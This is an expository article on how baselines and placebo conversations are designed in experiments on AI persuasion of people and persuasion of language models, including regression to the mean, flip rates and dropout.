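# Control Conversations in Studies of AI Persuasion and Its Carryover

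## What carryover means and what else can look like it

A control conversation is one that researchers hold with a comparison group to separate the effect of persuasion from the effects of what comes with it, such as the time it takes, the subject it brings up or the text it leaves behind. Studies of AI persuasion use control conversations both when a chatbot tries to change a person's mind and when another model or a prepared text argues with a language model. Some of these studies also look for carryover, where persuasion on one matter changes what the person or model later says or does about a different one.

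Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) describe such a case with an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as web search. Early in a session, the agent reads an argument that online privacy is each person's responsibility and that governments should mandate little, and it adopts that view. Later, a user asks it for a summary of treatments for type 2 diabetes, a topic the privacy argument did not cover. The summary reads well, but the agent's search log shows fewer sources and little attention to recent clinical updates. This case is only an illustration, and when the team measured real web searches, agents browsed more after persuasive text than after neutral text.

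Suppose someone did observe the narrower search. To attribute it to the privacy argument, they would need to know how the same agent looks up diabetes treatments when nobody has argued with it about privacy. It is hard to choose what should replace the argument in that comparison session. If nothing does, the two sessions differ in length as well as in persuasion. If a chat about recipes replaces it, the sessions can match in length but still differ in subject.

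### Stance and carryover

A stance is the position a person or model states on a question, such as agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 or a choice between two claims. A stance probe is a question researchers ask before or after a conversation to record the stance. Neither term implies anything about inner belief. Jeong and colleagues point out that a model's changed answer may be surface compliance with the conversation. People can also state positions they don't believe.

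Persuasion carryover is an effect of persuasion on later answers or actions that the persuasion was not about. The outcome must be as unrelated to the persuasion as diabetes is to privacy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. This is not carryover, because signing was what the chatbots asked for. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether a language model's actions shift along with its stated views, for instance whether a model that supports veganism picks a vegan restaurant. This is not carryover either, because the actions and the views concern the same topic.

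A change of stance also doesn't guarantee a change of action, even on the same cause. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second petition experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight data points. Researchers studying carryover into action therefore have to measure the action itself.

### What a person keeps and what a model keeps

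A person's memory of a conversation is selective and fades. But when a language model gets the diabetes question in the same session, the whole argument is still word for word in its context (the text it takes in when it produces an answer), unless the researchers have cleared it. If the model's weights stay fixed and it has no other memory, a new stance could also exist only in the context. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has adopted a new position or is merely continuing a text that contains an argument.

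In other respects, models are easier to study. Researchers can restart a model with an empty context and run the same task hundreds of times, with and without the argument, but they cannot return a person to the moment before the conversation. Restarting also removes any trace of an earlier probe, which a person may remember. Fatigue and the wish to be a good participant are mainly problems in studies with people.

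### Other causes of the same shift

Measurement noise can be mistaken for carryover. A person asked twice how far they agree with a policy will give slightly different answers, even if nothing happened in between. Language models' answers vary too, because the models usually choose their words with some randomness. This noise averages out over many subjects, unless the researchers selected them by their first answers. Then it produces regression to the mean, in which extreme first measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones even when nothing has caused a change. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* gives the example of patients who seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Most will improve through ordinary fluctuation, so even a worthless treatment appears to work. Persuasion studies often select subjects in a similar way. In *Just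 the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories and analysed only believers, people who rated their theory at 50 or higher out of 100. In their second experiment, the average first rating was about 81.

A scoring rule can introduce the same bias without selecting anyone. Geng and colleagues score a model's change in agreement as its second answer minus its first, with the sign reversed if the first was above 50, so that movement away from its initial side of the scale counts as positive. Imagine a model with no leaning, whose every answer is 50 plus random noise, and a conversation that has no effect. If the first answer is 58 or 42, the second will still be 50 on average, so the average score is +8 in either case. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected score is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so noise of 10 points yields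 about 8 points of apparent persuasion. This is the worst case, since the bias shrinks as the model's real position moves away from the midpoint. Noise of that size could not produce the 29.4 points that Geng and colleagues report for GPT-5 after persuasion with factual information, but in the worst case it could account for most of the 8.6 points they report for GPT-OSS-120B.

Being asked a question twice can also change the answer. A question about privacy makes people think about privacy, and they may then reconsider or feel bound by their first answer. Researchers who run trials of brief advice on drinking have long worried about this, because participants in their control groups commonly drink less by the end too. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, suspected that regression to the mean explained part of this decline. They followed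 967 people in New Zealand for six months and found that those with higher first scores on a drinking questionnaire tended to show larger falls. A decline in a single control group can therefore reflect both regression to the mean and the effect of being asked.

The time and effort a conversation takes can also have effects that look like carryover. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a persuasive chat of up to 500 seconds with a 30-second video on an unrelated topic. The chat group may have spent nearly eight minutes longer on the task, typing as well as reading, before the final question.

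For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the length of the context. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts, with no opponent trying to convince them, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stances. On conservative texts, more reading generally meant more change. Masking the sentences closest in meaning to the survey questions made no consistent difference, so those sentences do not seem to have caused the change. The remaining explanations are the general slant of the texts and their length. Because the texts were slanted, the experiment cannot show how much change length alone would cause.

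People may also change their minds about a tax just from spending ten minutes thinking about it, whichever side they heard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had Americans discuss policy proposals with chatbots. Half of its twelve topics were about chatbots, so merely using one might also shift opinion. The study had a quarter of the participants chat about travel instead. This controls well for the effect of using a chatbot, but less well for the effect of thinking about the issue, because people who are planning a holiday have little reason to think about tax policy.

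Priming occurs when recent exposure to a word, topic or tone affects a person's later behavior without changing their stance. An argument full of warnings about surveillance might make a reader warier of the next website they visit, medical or otherwise, even if it didn't persuade them. Similarly, context leakage occurs when earlier text still in a model's context directly shapes a later answer without the model having adopted a new stance. For example, the agent might reuse words from the privacy argument in its search queries.

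A subject who has just given in once may also be more willing to agree with whatever comes next. This is a particular problem for studies of carryover, because a general willingness to agree would show up on unrelated questions, which is also where carryover should appear.

Finally, participants may guess what the experimenter wants and respond accordingly, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics (Orne, 1962). This may be a smaller problem than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) questioned participants again five to ten months after a political conversation with an AI and still found a difference from the control group,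 which is hard to explain by a wish to please researchers. But the difference had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and this argument applies only to the part that lasted.

### Why before and after is not enough

In a simple before-and-after comparison, all of this counts as persuasion. Geng and colleagues, for example, define a belief shift by comparing a model's answer y to a question x when the context is empty, p(y | x, ∅), with its answer after some context c, p(y | x, c). Under this definition, any text that changes the answer produces a belief shift, whether or not it persuades.

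A test by Jeong and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They had three small language models choose between opposing claims, showed them a text, asked again, and asked once more after eight unrelated exchanges. The table gives the share of trials in which a model switched sides and stayed there, for texts that used no persuasion tactic and for texts that appealed to authority.

| Model | No tactic | Appeal to authority | Difference (points) |
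|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 51.5% | 69.4% | +17.9 |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 32.7% | 43.9% | +11.2 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 86.7% | 75.0% | −11.7 |

The appeal to authority did not make llama-3.1-8b switch more often. The model switched in three quarters of the trials with that tactic, but it switched even more often when nobody used a tactic on it. Comparing only its answers before and after the appeal would make it look like the most persuadable of the three models. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns of the same problem in health research, where regression to the mean is easily mistaken for the effect of a programme if there is no equivalent comparison group.

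### The basic estimate

The remedy is to compare two groups after the fact. The baseline is the condition with which researchers compare the persuaded condition, and a contrast is the difference in outcome between two conditions. The basic estimate is the contrast

effect = mean outcome after persuasion − mean outcome in the baseline.

Random assignment justifies this subtraction. If chance alone decides who hears the argument, the two groups will on average start out alike in their opinions, their moods and the noise in their first answers, and regression to the mean will affect both equally. With a language model, researchers start each run afresh and vary only the text before the task, over enough runs for the noise to average out.

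Most studies also adjust for the first measurement. In its simplest form the adjusted estimate comes from the equation

post = a + b × pre + τ × persuaded + error,

where pre and post are the two stance measurements, "persuaded" is 1 for the persuaded group and 0 for the baseline, and τ is the effect. The coefficient b expresses how closely second answers follow first ones. Subtracting each first answer from the second would amount to fixing b at 1, whereas the equation allows extreme first answers to drift back. It also corrects for small chance differences between the groups and makes τ more precise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues use a fuller version, which adds the policy issue, the number of earlier conversations a participant has had, and terms for the individual persuader and participant.

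In the conspiracy experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the persuasive dialogue and by 1.4 points after a chat on an unrelated subject. The difference is 13.2 points, or 13.1 after adjusting for the first rating. Regression to the mean was a serious possibility because the sample consisted of committed believers, but its effect here was minor.

Carryover studies often don't measure the outcome before the conversation, because the first measurement could affect the second. An agent that had already researched diabetes once, for example, would still have its old notes in context the second time. Researchers then have to estimate the effect by comparing groups, perhaps adjusting for related measurements. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied donations to a charity, they adjusted for how much participants supported the charity and how willing they were to give before the conversation.

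Even with perfect random assignment, τ is the effect of everything that differs between the two conditions, of which persuasion may be only a part. What it means depends on the baseline. Five are in use or have been proposed:

- The no-conversation baseline consists of the same probes and tasks with no conversation in between, so that the agent goes straight to diabetes.
- A placebo conversation is a non-persuasive conversation on an unrelated topic, such as recipes, which researchers build to resemble the persuasive one in form.
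- A same-topic neutral conversation is about the persuasive topic but its designers mean it to argue for no side, as an even-handed account of privacy law would.
- Irrelevant-topic persuasion is real persuasion, by the same methods, on a matter unrelated to the measured outcome, for instance a case against tenure for university professors.
- Opposite-direction persuasion is persuasion on the same topic towards the contrary stance, here that governments must do more to protect privacy.

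Researchers can length-match any baseline that includes a conversation, which means making that conversation as long as the persuasive one in a stated unit, either turns, words, minutes or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). The choice of unit matters because two conversations with the same number of turns can differ greatly in how much the participant has to read. In the first experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, more than five times the 54 that elite human debaters wrote.

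## Baselines with no conversation

The no-conversation baseline is the simplest of the five to build. In studies of people, researchers ask participants how far they agree with a policy, then randomly assign some to talk with a chatbot before a second survey. The rest take the second survey either directly or after an unrelated pause, such as a short video. Someone who answered 84 a minute ago can remember the number and repeat it, while someone who has just talked for ten minutes is more likely to work out an answer afresh. Suppose a study admits only committed believers, whose first ratings average 81 but would average 78 if the researchers asked them many times. After a conversation that has no effect, the chatbot group's average will drop to 78. If the baseline group repeats its old answers from memory, its average will stay at 81, and the conversation will appear to have lowered belief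 by three points. A pause as long as the conversation makes this error less likely.

To get a baseline for a language model, researchers ask it the same question in two fresh contexts, with the same wording and randomness settings. The second answer can't depend on the first, so no pause is needed. But if the persuaded model's first answer is still in its context, that may make its second answer more consistent with the first, and two fresh contexts won't capture this effect. In that case, the baseline model's first answer should stay in its context too.

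When the two groups match in these respects, comparing them removes noise, the effect of being asked twice, and regression to the mean. The difference between them can still reflect things that any conversation would bring, persuasive or not, such as extra time or text, a topic to think about, or a habit of agreeing.

### How often answers change by chance

Suppose a model choosing between claims A and B picks A with probability p each time, independently of its earlier answers. Its answer flips on a retest if it picks A then B or B then A, each with probability p(1 − p), so the expected share of retests with a flip is 2p(1 − p). A model that picks A 70% of the time flips in 42% of retests, and one that picks A 90% of the time flips in 18%. The maximum is 50%, for a model with no preference.

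Researchers have to measure the flip rate by retesting each question, because they can't calculate it from a model's average preference alone. If a model always picks A on half of the questions and picks A or B with equal probability on the other half, it picks A 75% of the time overall. Calculating the flip rate from that average gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, but the real rate is 25%.

Subtracting the baseline flip rate from the flip rate after persuasion is also a poor measure of persuasion's effect. Suppose an argument for B lowers the probability of picking A from p to q. The flip rate becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which exceeds the baseline rate by (2p − 1)(p − q). If the probability of A falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the flip rate rises only from 42% to 58%. If the model had no initial preference, the flip rate stays at 50% however well the argument works. A better measure is the change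 in how often the model picks A, which in the first example falls from 70% in the baseline to 30% after persuasion.

Ratings scored as movement away from the first answer carry the upward bias already described, about 8 points for a model at the midpoint with noise of 10. For any true position μ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected score is

2σφ((50 − μ)/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the result for σ = 10, ignoring the limits of the scale at 0 and 100.

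| True position | Apparent movement with no real change |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 points |
| 55 | 7.0 points |
| 60 | 4.8 points |
| 70 | 1.1 points |
| 80 | 0.1 points |

The bias fades at a true position of 80 because noise rarely determines which side of the midpoint the first answer falls on. A first answer that was too high still adds to the score, but one that was too low now subtracts from it, so the two errors cancel out on average.

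### Belief shifts without a retest

These calculations are directly relevant to the study by Geng and colleagues, which measured a model's stance before and after it debated another model, listened to one that was trying to persuade it, read long texts or did research on the web. The team recorded the stance as a choice between two statements and as a 0-100 rating. They also gave the model a practical decision to make, and GPT-5-mini judged which side its action supported.

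The debates and persuasive conversations covered 30 safety queries (requests that one model would answer and another would refuse) and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs of each for every pair of models. In a debate, each model defended its own view. In a persuasive conversation, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's view with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts and data or citing respected leaders. GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7% of cases after debate and in 72.7% after persuasion with information.

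The paper and its appendices report no retest in an empty context, so the share of these changes due to noise is unknown. Some of the results are too large for noise alone. A model that hasn't changed will flip in at most half of retests on average, well below 72.7%. The 54.7% is close to that limit, but noise could explain it only if GPT-5 had almost no preference on nearly every question. Noise is also unlikely to explain the 29.4-point movement in GPT-5's ratings, since even ratings chosen uniformly at random from the whole scale would score only 25 on average.

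GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to interpret. It changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its choices in each of the six conditions, which were a debate and five persuasion techniques. A model that picks its preferred answer 86% of the time would change its choice about as often with no conversation. The rates could be similar because the model's choices vary randomly by the same amount in every condition, or because every technique persuades it equally well. Retesting it without a conversation could distinguish these explanations.

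The choice of questions may add to the problem. Geng and colleagues used questions on which the paired models took opposite sides, but some of these disagreements are due to chance. If two models each pick A 90% of the time and B otherwise, they will disagree on 18% of single tries. When they are retested after disagreeing, the model that picked B has a 90% chance of switching to A, and the model that picked A has a 10% chance of switching to B. Their average flip rate is therefore 50%, compared with 18% if the questions hadn't been selected for disagreement. This increase occurs only if the answers used to select the questions also served as the first measurement. It doesn't occur where the models really disagree, for instance because one of them always refuses a certain request.

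The reading and research experiments avoid this difficulty because they used a fixed list of 51 political survey questions. They also allow a rough check on noise. Reading a political text at length or researching the same work online changed the models' stated choices much less. The table gives the percentage of choices and actions that changed.

| Model | Choices after reading | Choices after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
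|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok-4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |

GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its choices after research and 13.5% after reading. Noise should affect answers in both cases, so unless research made GPT-5 more consistent, noise can explain a change rate of little more than 1.7%, and most of the changes after reading must have another cause. However, the actions of GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4 changed about as often after research as after reading. We would expect this if most of the changes in action were noise, either in the models' decisions or in GPT-5-mini's judgments of them. Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in behavior align with changes in stated belief, though sometimes to a different degree. Without a retest of the actions,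 these figures only weakly support that conclusion.

The persuasive conversations give better evidence of a real change in action. GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet changed their actions more often as the number of rounds rose from two to ten, and noise would not grow with the number of rounds. But more rounds meant both more persuasion and a longer context, and a no-conversation baseline cannot separate the effects of the two.

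Geng and colleagues also tested whether the average share of changed answers per text was greater than zero. For GPT-5, the average in this test was 5.3% (p = 0.026). But this share can't be negative, and any noise in the answers makes it positive, so even a model that no text could influence would pass the test if its answers varied enough. The average should instead be compared with the flip rate in an empty context. Measuring that rate by asking each of the 51 questions 20 times would take 1,020 short answers per model, far less text than the books and speeches the models read.

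### A conversation that argued for nothing

A retest accounts for noise, but it doesn't show how an ordinary conversation affects people's answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, provide some evidence of that effect, because their chatbots were not meant to persuade anyone. They randomly assigned 200 American adults, 50 per group, to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to a baseline group. Every participant was given three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The chatbot groups used AI only for the second dilemma.

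The chatbots acted as "thinking partners", instructed to help the participant reason but not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Participants rated the questionnaire items from 1 to 6. The outcome was the weight they gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

Instead of having a conversation, the baseline group read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same dilemma. AI models had written the text, which restated considerations already present in the dilemma. It appeared in the same interface, under the same "AI assistant" heading, but participants could not reply to it. This baseline controls for more than two surveys with nothing between them would, because both groups thought about the dilemma and read what an AI had written about it.

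After the conversation, participants had moved towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the change in the baseline group. These effects were moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from self-enhancement, the group of values concerned with success and power. On the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the baseline group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

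A baseline can remove differences caused by the questionnaire itself. Rahman and colleagues split theirs into three parts and used a different one after each dilemma, so that nobody answered the same question twice. The parts weren't perfectly equivalent, and average scores on some groups of values differed by up to 0.37 points between parts, about as much as the conversations appeared to change them. In a before-and-after comparison, someone who got a high-scoring part second would seem to have changed their values. But all four groups received the parts in the same balanced orders, and the analysis adjusted for them, so these differences can't explain the contrast between groups.

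The agreement between the three chatbots is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three contrasts use the same 50 baseline participants. If that group happened to score low after the second dilemma, all three conversations would appear to have had an effect. But this probably doesn't fully explain the results, because personal values in all three chatbot groups rose after the conversation and fell again after the next dilemma, while in the baseline group they rose gradually throughout.

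It is also unclear what about the conversations caused the shift. The second part of the study took the chatbot groups 12.4 to 13.7 minutes and the baseline group 9.1. Rahman and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the interaction from that of the extra time. Participants who received more words from the chatbot didn't shift more, which is some evidence that the amount of AI text wasn't the cause. But they also had to write at least five messages or keep going until a ten-minute limit, and writing those messages may have made them think harder about what they would want for themselves.

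The trial found shifts of about 0.4 points in participants' values, relative to this baseline, after conversations that were not supposed to argue for anything. Those conversations were not necessarily neutral in effect, since the chatbots may still have stressed some considerations more than others. Suppose a chatbot had instead argued for taking the job, and participants' values had shifted by the same amount. Researchers might call this persuasion carryover, because the argument was about a job and the questionnaire was about values in general. But with only a no-conversation baseline, they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from the argument.

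### Two meanings of "no persuasive conversation"

Some reports don't make clear whether the control group had a conversation at all. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is an important example. Across three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group.

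The article describes this as a group "in which there was no persuasive conversation (unless stated otherwise)". Its members may have gone from one survey to the next without talking to anyone, or they may have had a placebo conversation or a same-topic neutral conversation with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them. The main text doesn't specify which, and the details of how each experiment allocated participants are in the supplement. "Unless stated otherwise" also means that the control condition may differ between comparisons.

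The difference affects what the 11.8 points measure. If the control participants had no conversation, the figure is the total effect of nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot, including any effect of simply chatting with one. If they had a non-persuasive conversation, the figure is closer to the effect of the persuasion itself. In either case, the control participants did spend some time thinking about the issue, because the common design asked participants to explain their opinion in writing before the experiment continued.

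Many of the article's main findings don't depend on what the control participants did, because they compare persuaded groups with one another. For instance, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving it personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points.

Two of the experiments also included groups that read a 200-word persuasive message and had no conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a message by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. The effect of the messages can't come from chatting, so a short written argument could achieve a large part of what the conversations did. The additional effect of the conversations is harder to interpret. Participants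 in a conversation could raise objections and get answers, but they also spent longer on the issue and probably read more arguments.

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, the shift in values had disappeared by the next task, minutes later. The two studies measured different things, and a political opinion may be more durable than the momentary weight someone gives to success. But if the effect of merely having a conversation fades as quickly as it did in the values trial, it cannot explain much of a difference that remains after a month.

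Dropout is another problem when only one group has a conversation. A long conversation gives participants more opportunity to leave, and those who stay may be more interested in the topic or more patient with arguments. The groups that answer the final question are then no longer comparable, despite random assignment. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment but before giving a final answer, and some evidence suggested that the rate differed between conditions. The team therefore repeated its analyses with each missing final answer replaced by that person's first answer, as if nobody who left had changed their mind. The key results were substantively the same.

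## Placebo conversations in trials with people

When only one group has a conversation, researchers can see which of its members finish it, but not which members of the other group would have finished. Political scientists faced this problem in door-to-door studies long before anyone tested chatbots. They solved it by also visiting people in the control group and talking to them about a different topic.

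### Who would have answered the door

Suppose researchers want to know whether a canvasser's visit makes people more likely to vote. One person in five answers the door. Of those who answer, 60% would have voted anyway, compared with 40% of those who don't. A control group that nobody visits contains both kinds of people, so 44% of it votes. If the visit has no effect, 60% of the people who spoke to the canvasser will still vote, and comparing them with the control group will make the visit appear to have raised turnout by 16 points.

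Researchers can avoid this error by comparing everyone they assigned to a visit with everyone they didn't, then dividing the difference by the share of the visit group who answered. This gives the right result on average, as long as a knock that nobody answers has no effect. But when only a fifth of them answer, dividing by 0.2 makes any chance difference between the groups five times as large.

In *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, Nickerson (2005) analysed an alternative design in which canvassers visit both the treatment and control groups. They urge the treatment group to vote and talk to the control group about a subject that shouldn't affect turnout, such as recycling. If they don't mention the subject until the door is open, it can't influence who answers. Researchers can then leave out everyone who didn't answer and still compare similar groups.

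How much precision this gains depends on how many people answer. Suppose canvassers have time to visit n doors, a share c of people answer, and the outcome has variance σ². With an unvisited control group of the same size, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²/(nc²). If canvassers give the placebo talk at half of the doors, nc/2 people hear each message, and the variance is 4σ²/(nc). Therefore

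variance without a placebo ÷ variance with a placebo = 1/(2c).

When one person in five answers, a study without a placebo would need 2.5 times as many visits as one with a placebo to be equally precise. When more than half of people answer, the placebo makes the estimate less precise because it uses up half of the visits.

Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments with Survey Outcomes*, applied this reasoning to attitudes, which, unlike turnout, don't appear in public records. Researchers have to pay for surveys to measure attitudes, and a placebo lets them survey only the people who came to the door. Broockman and Kalla had already used the design in Miami, where canvassers talked to one group about transgender people and to the other about recycling.

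### From doorsteps to chat windows

In online trials, most people who start a chat also finish it. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, about 95% of participants stayed to the end even in the group with the most dropouts. According to the formula above, a placebo then nearly doubles the variance for a given number of chats. Researchers accept this cost because the placebo has another purpose online, which is to remove the effects of the conversation itself. Roughly,

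- change after persuasion = noise + chatting + topic + arguments
- change after placebo = noise + chatting
- difference = topic + arguments.

Here "noise" includes regression to the mean and the effect of being asked twice. "Chatting" covers the time, the typing and any effect of talking with an AI. "Topic" is the effect of thinking about the issue again. The subtraction works if these effects are additive and the placebo's own subject doesn't affect the outcome.

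A placebo also helps researchers compare people who finish a chat, but it works less well here than in doorstep canvassing. A canvasser can withhold the subject until someone opens the door, whereas chat participants learn it from the instructions or the first message and can leave at any point after that. The placebo accounts for dropout among people who dislike typing to a machine, because they will probably leave either chat. But people who dislike being contradicted may leave the persuasive chat when they would have finished one about pets. The people who finish the two chats may therefore differ, even though those who start them are alike on average.

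### Arguing about conspiracies, or about nothing in particular

The best-known trial with this design is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement. Participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only those who answered 50 or higher.

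The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of these believers to three rounds of conversation with the model, which was instructed to persuade them that the theory was false. It received each participant's reasons as the opening message so it could respond to them. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40% had a similarly structured conversation with the model about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated the original statement again afterward.

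| | Fall in belief after debunking | Fall in belief after placebo | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 21.4% | 1.0% | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
| Second experiment | 19.4% | 2.9% | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |

The percentages are relative to each group's starting level, and the differences are in points on the rating scale. In a third experiment, with less attentive participants from another survey company, the difference was 11.0 points.

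Regression to the mean could have been substantial even though ratings fell only slightly in the placebo groups, because another influence may have raised them at the same time. For example, participants may have become more attached to a theory after writing out their reasons for it. Subtracting the placebo group's change from the treatment group's change removes the net effect of these influences, because participants in both groups wrote out their reasons and met the same entry requirement.

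Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change from their ratings immediately after the conversation. Because they also followed the placebo group over those two months, they could check whether belief in the same theories had fallen without debunking, perhaps because of something in the news. The placebo group also allowed them to look for carryover, and they found that belief in conspiracy theories nobody had discussed fell as well.

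The placebo, like the travel chats in *DeliberationBench*, did not make participants think about the issue. Some believers might have become less certain just by going over their reasons again with a patient listener, and the 16.8-point difference includes any such effect.

### Three unrelated topics

The topic of a placebo conversation can affect the result, so Costello and colleagues used three topics in the second study of *Just the Facts*. They randomly assigned 58 placebo participants to talk about whether cats or dogs are better companions, 75 to talk about firefighters, and 70 to talk about their experiences with the American medical system. Another 336 participants had a debunking conversation, and 364 read a single debunking message tailored to their reasons. The analysis covered these 903 people, and GPT-5.2 wrote the AI's messages in every group.

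Belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the debunking conversation and from 80.6 to 79.2 after the placebo. Among people who started above the midpoint of 50, 75 of 324 (23%) ended below it after debunking, compared with 3 of 197 after the placebo. Ordinary variation in people's answers could move a few believers below the midpoint, but far fewer than 23%.

The single message lowered belief by 11.8 points, 10.3 more than the placebo. This comparison is less clean because people who read the message did not chat with anyone. If chatting itself lowered belief, subtracting the placebo group's change would underestimate the message's effect. Belief in the placebo group hardly moved, so the error can't be large unless something else in that group cancelled out an effect of chatting.

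Costello and colleagues also used the placebo result to interpret their first study, which had no placebo group. In one condition, the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, and belief fell by 3.8 points. About 1.4 points of that drop may occur after any conversation, which would leave 2.4 points for everything the AI did. This correction is rough because the first study used different participants and an older model.

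The AI received different instructions for each of the three placebo topics. For medical care, it was told to ask open-ended questions and let participants describe their experiences in detail, including how those experiences had affected their trust in healthcare. For firefighters, it was told to encourage storytelling. For cats and dogs, it was told to have "a thoughtful and stimulating debate". This debate was closer in form to the debunking conversation than the other two conversations, which were interviews.

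Whether a topic is unrelated also depends on what a participant believes. A conversation about trust in doctors is hardly neutral for someone who thinks drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. Someone who suspects a government plot behind the September 11 attacks may discuss firefighters and think of the people who died in the towers. For both topics, the AI had instructions to avoid conspiracy theories, but participants could still make the connection themselves. Cats and dogs seem less likely to prompt such connections.

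Using several placebo topics reduces the risk that one unusual topic skews the result. Suppose each topic shifts the final rating by a different small amount, with a standard deviation of ω across topics. In a trial with one topic, recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it. Averaging over k randomly chosen topics reduces the error's standard deviation to ω/√k. If ω is 2 points, using three topics reduces the error's standard deviation to about 1.2 points.

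Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, took this idea much further. They argued that researchers rarely know which side effects of a treatment their placebo should reproduce, so they should average over many placebos instead of picking one. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 placebo texts for two survey experiments with 2,975 participants. With that many texts, an ω of 2 points would add an error of only 0.03 points. The same approach could work for conversations, since a chatbot can discuss a different topic with every participant.

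Averaging helps only with differences between topics. If every topic in the pool is pleasant, the placebo group may end up in a better mood than a group that has just had an argument, even if the pool contains 5,000 topics. A trial also can't reveal much about individual topics unless each has enough participants. With 58 to 75 people per topic, Costello and colleagues could easily have missed a two-point difference between the firefighter and pet topics.

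In a study of carryover, the placebo topic has to be unrelated to both the persuasive topic and the later task. For the agent that reads an argument about online privacy and then summarizes treatments for diabetes, recipes could be a poor placebo. They have nothing to do with privacy, but a conversation about sugar and portion sizes might lead the agent to search more on diet and less on drugs. The difference between the groups would then partly reflect the recipes, and someone could mistake it for an effect of the privacy argument. An unrelated topic is even harder to find when the outcome is broad, such as a questionnaire about personal values.

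### When people leave one chat more than the other

In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 18 of the 354 people who began the debunking conversation (5.08%) gave no final rating, compared with 5 of the 208 who began the placebo conversation (2.40%) and 0.82% of the single-message group. The differences in dropout among the three groups are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

Some people dropped out because of a technical fault. For eight of the dropouts, five in the debunking group and three in the placebo group, the first request to the model failed and they received no message from the AI. Excluding everyone whose first request failed, the dropout rates were 3.72% after debunking, 0.98% after the placebo and 0.83% after the single message. People didn't seem to mind a chat about pets or one message that disagreed with them. They left more often when the AI kept disagreeing, although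 this is based on only 13 dropouts in the debunking group.

If those 13 were the people the AI annoyed most, the average for the people who stayed would exaggerate how well debunking works. To check this, Costello and colleagues replaced each missing final rating with the person's first one, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had done. Adding 18 people whose ratings didn't change to the 336 who stayed reduces the average fall from 14.6 to 13.8 points. Adding 5 such people to the placebo group leaves its average fall at about 1.4 points. The difference between the groups shrinks from 13.2 to about 12.5 points, which is also what the researchers found after adjusting for first ratings.

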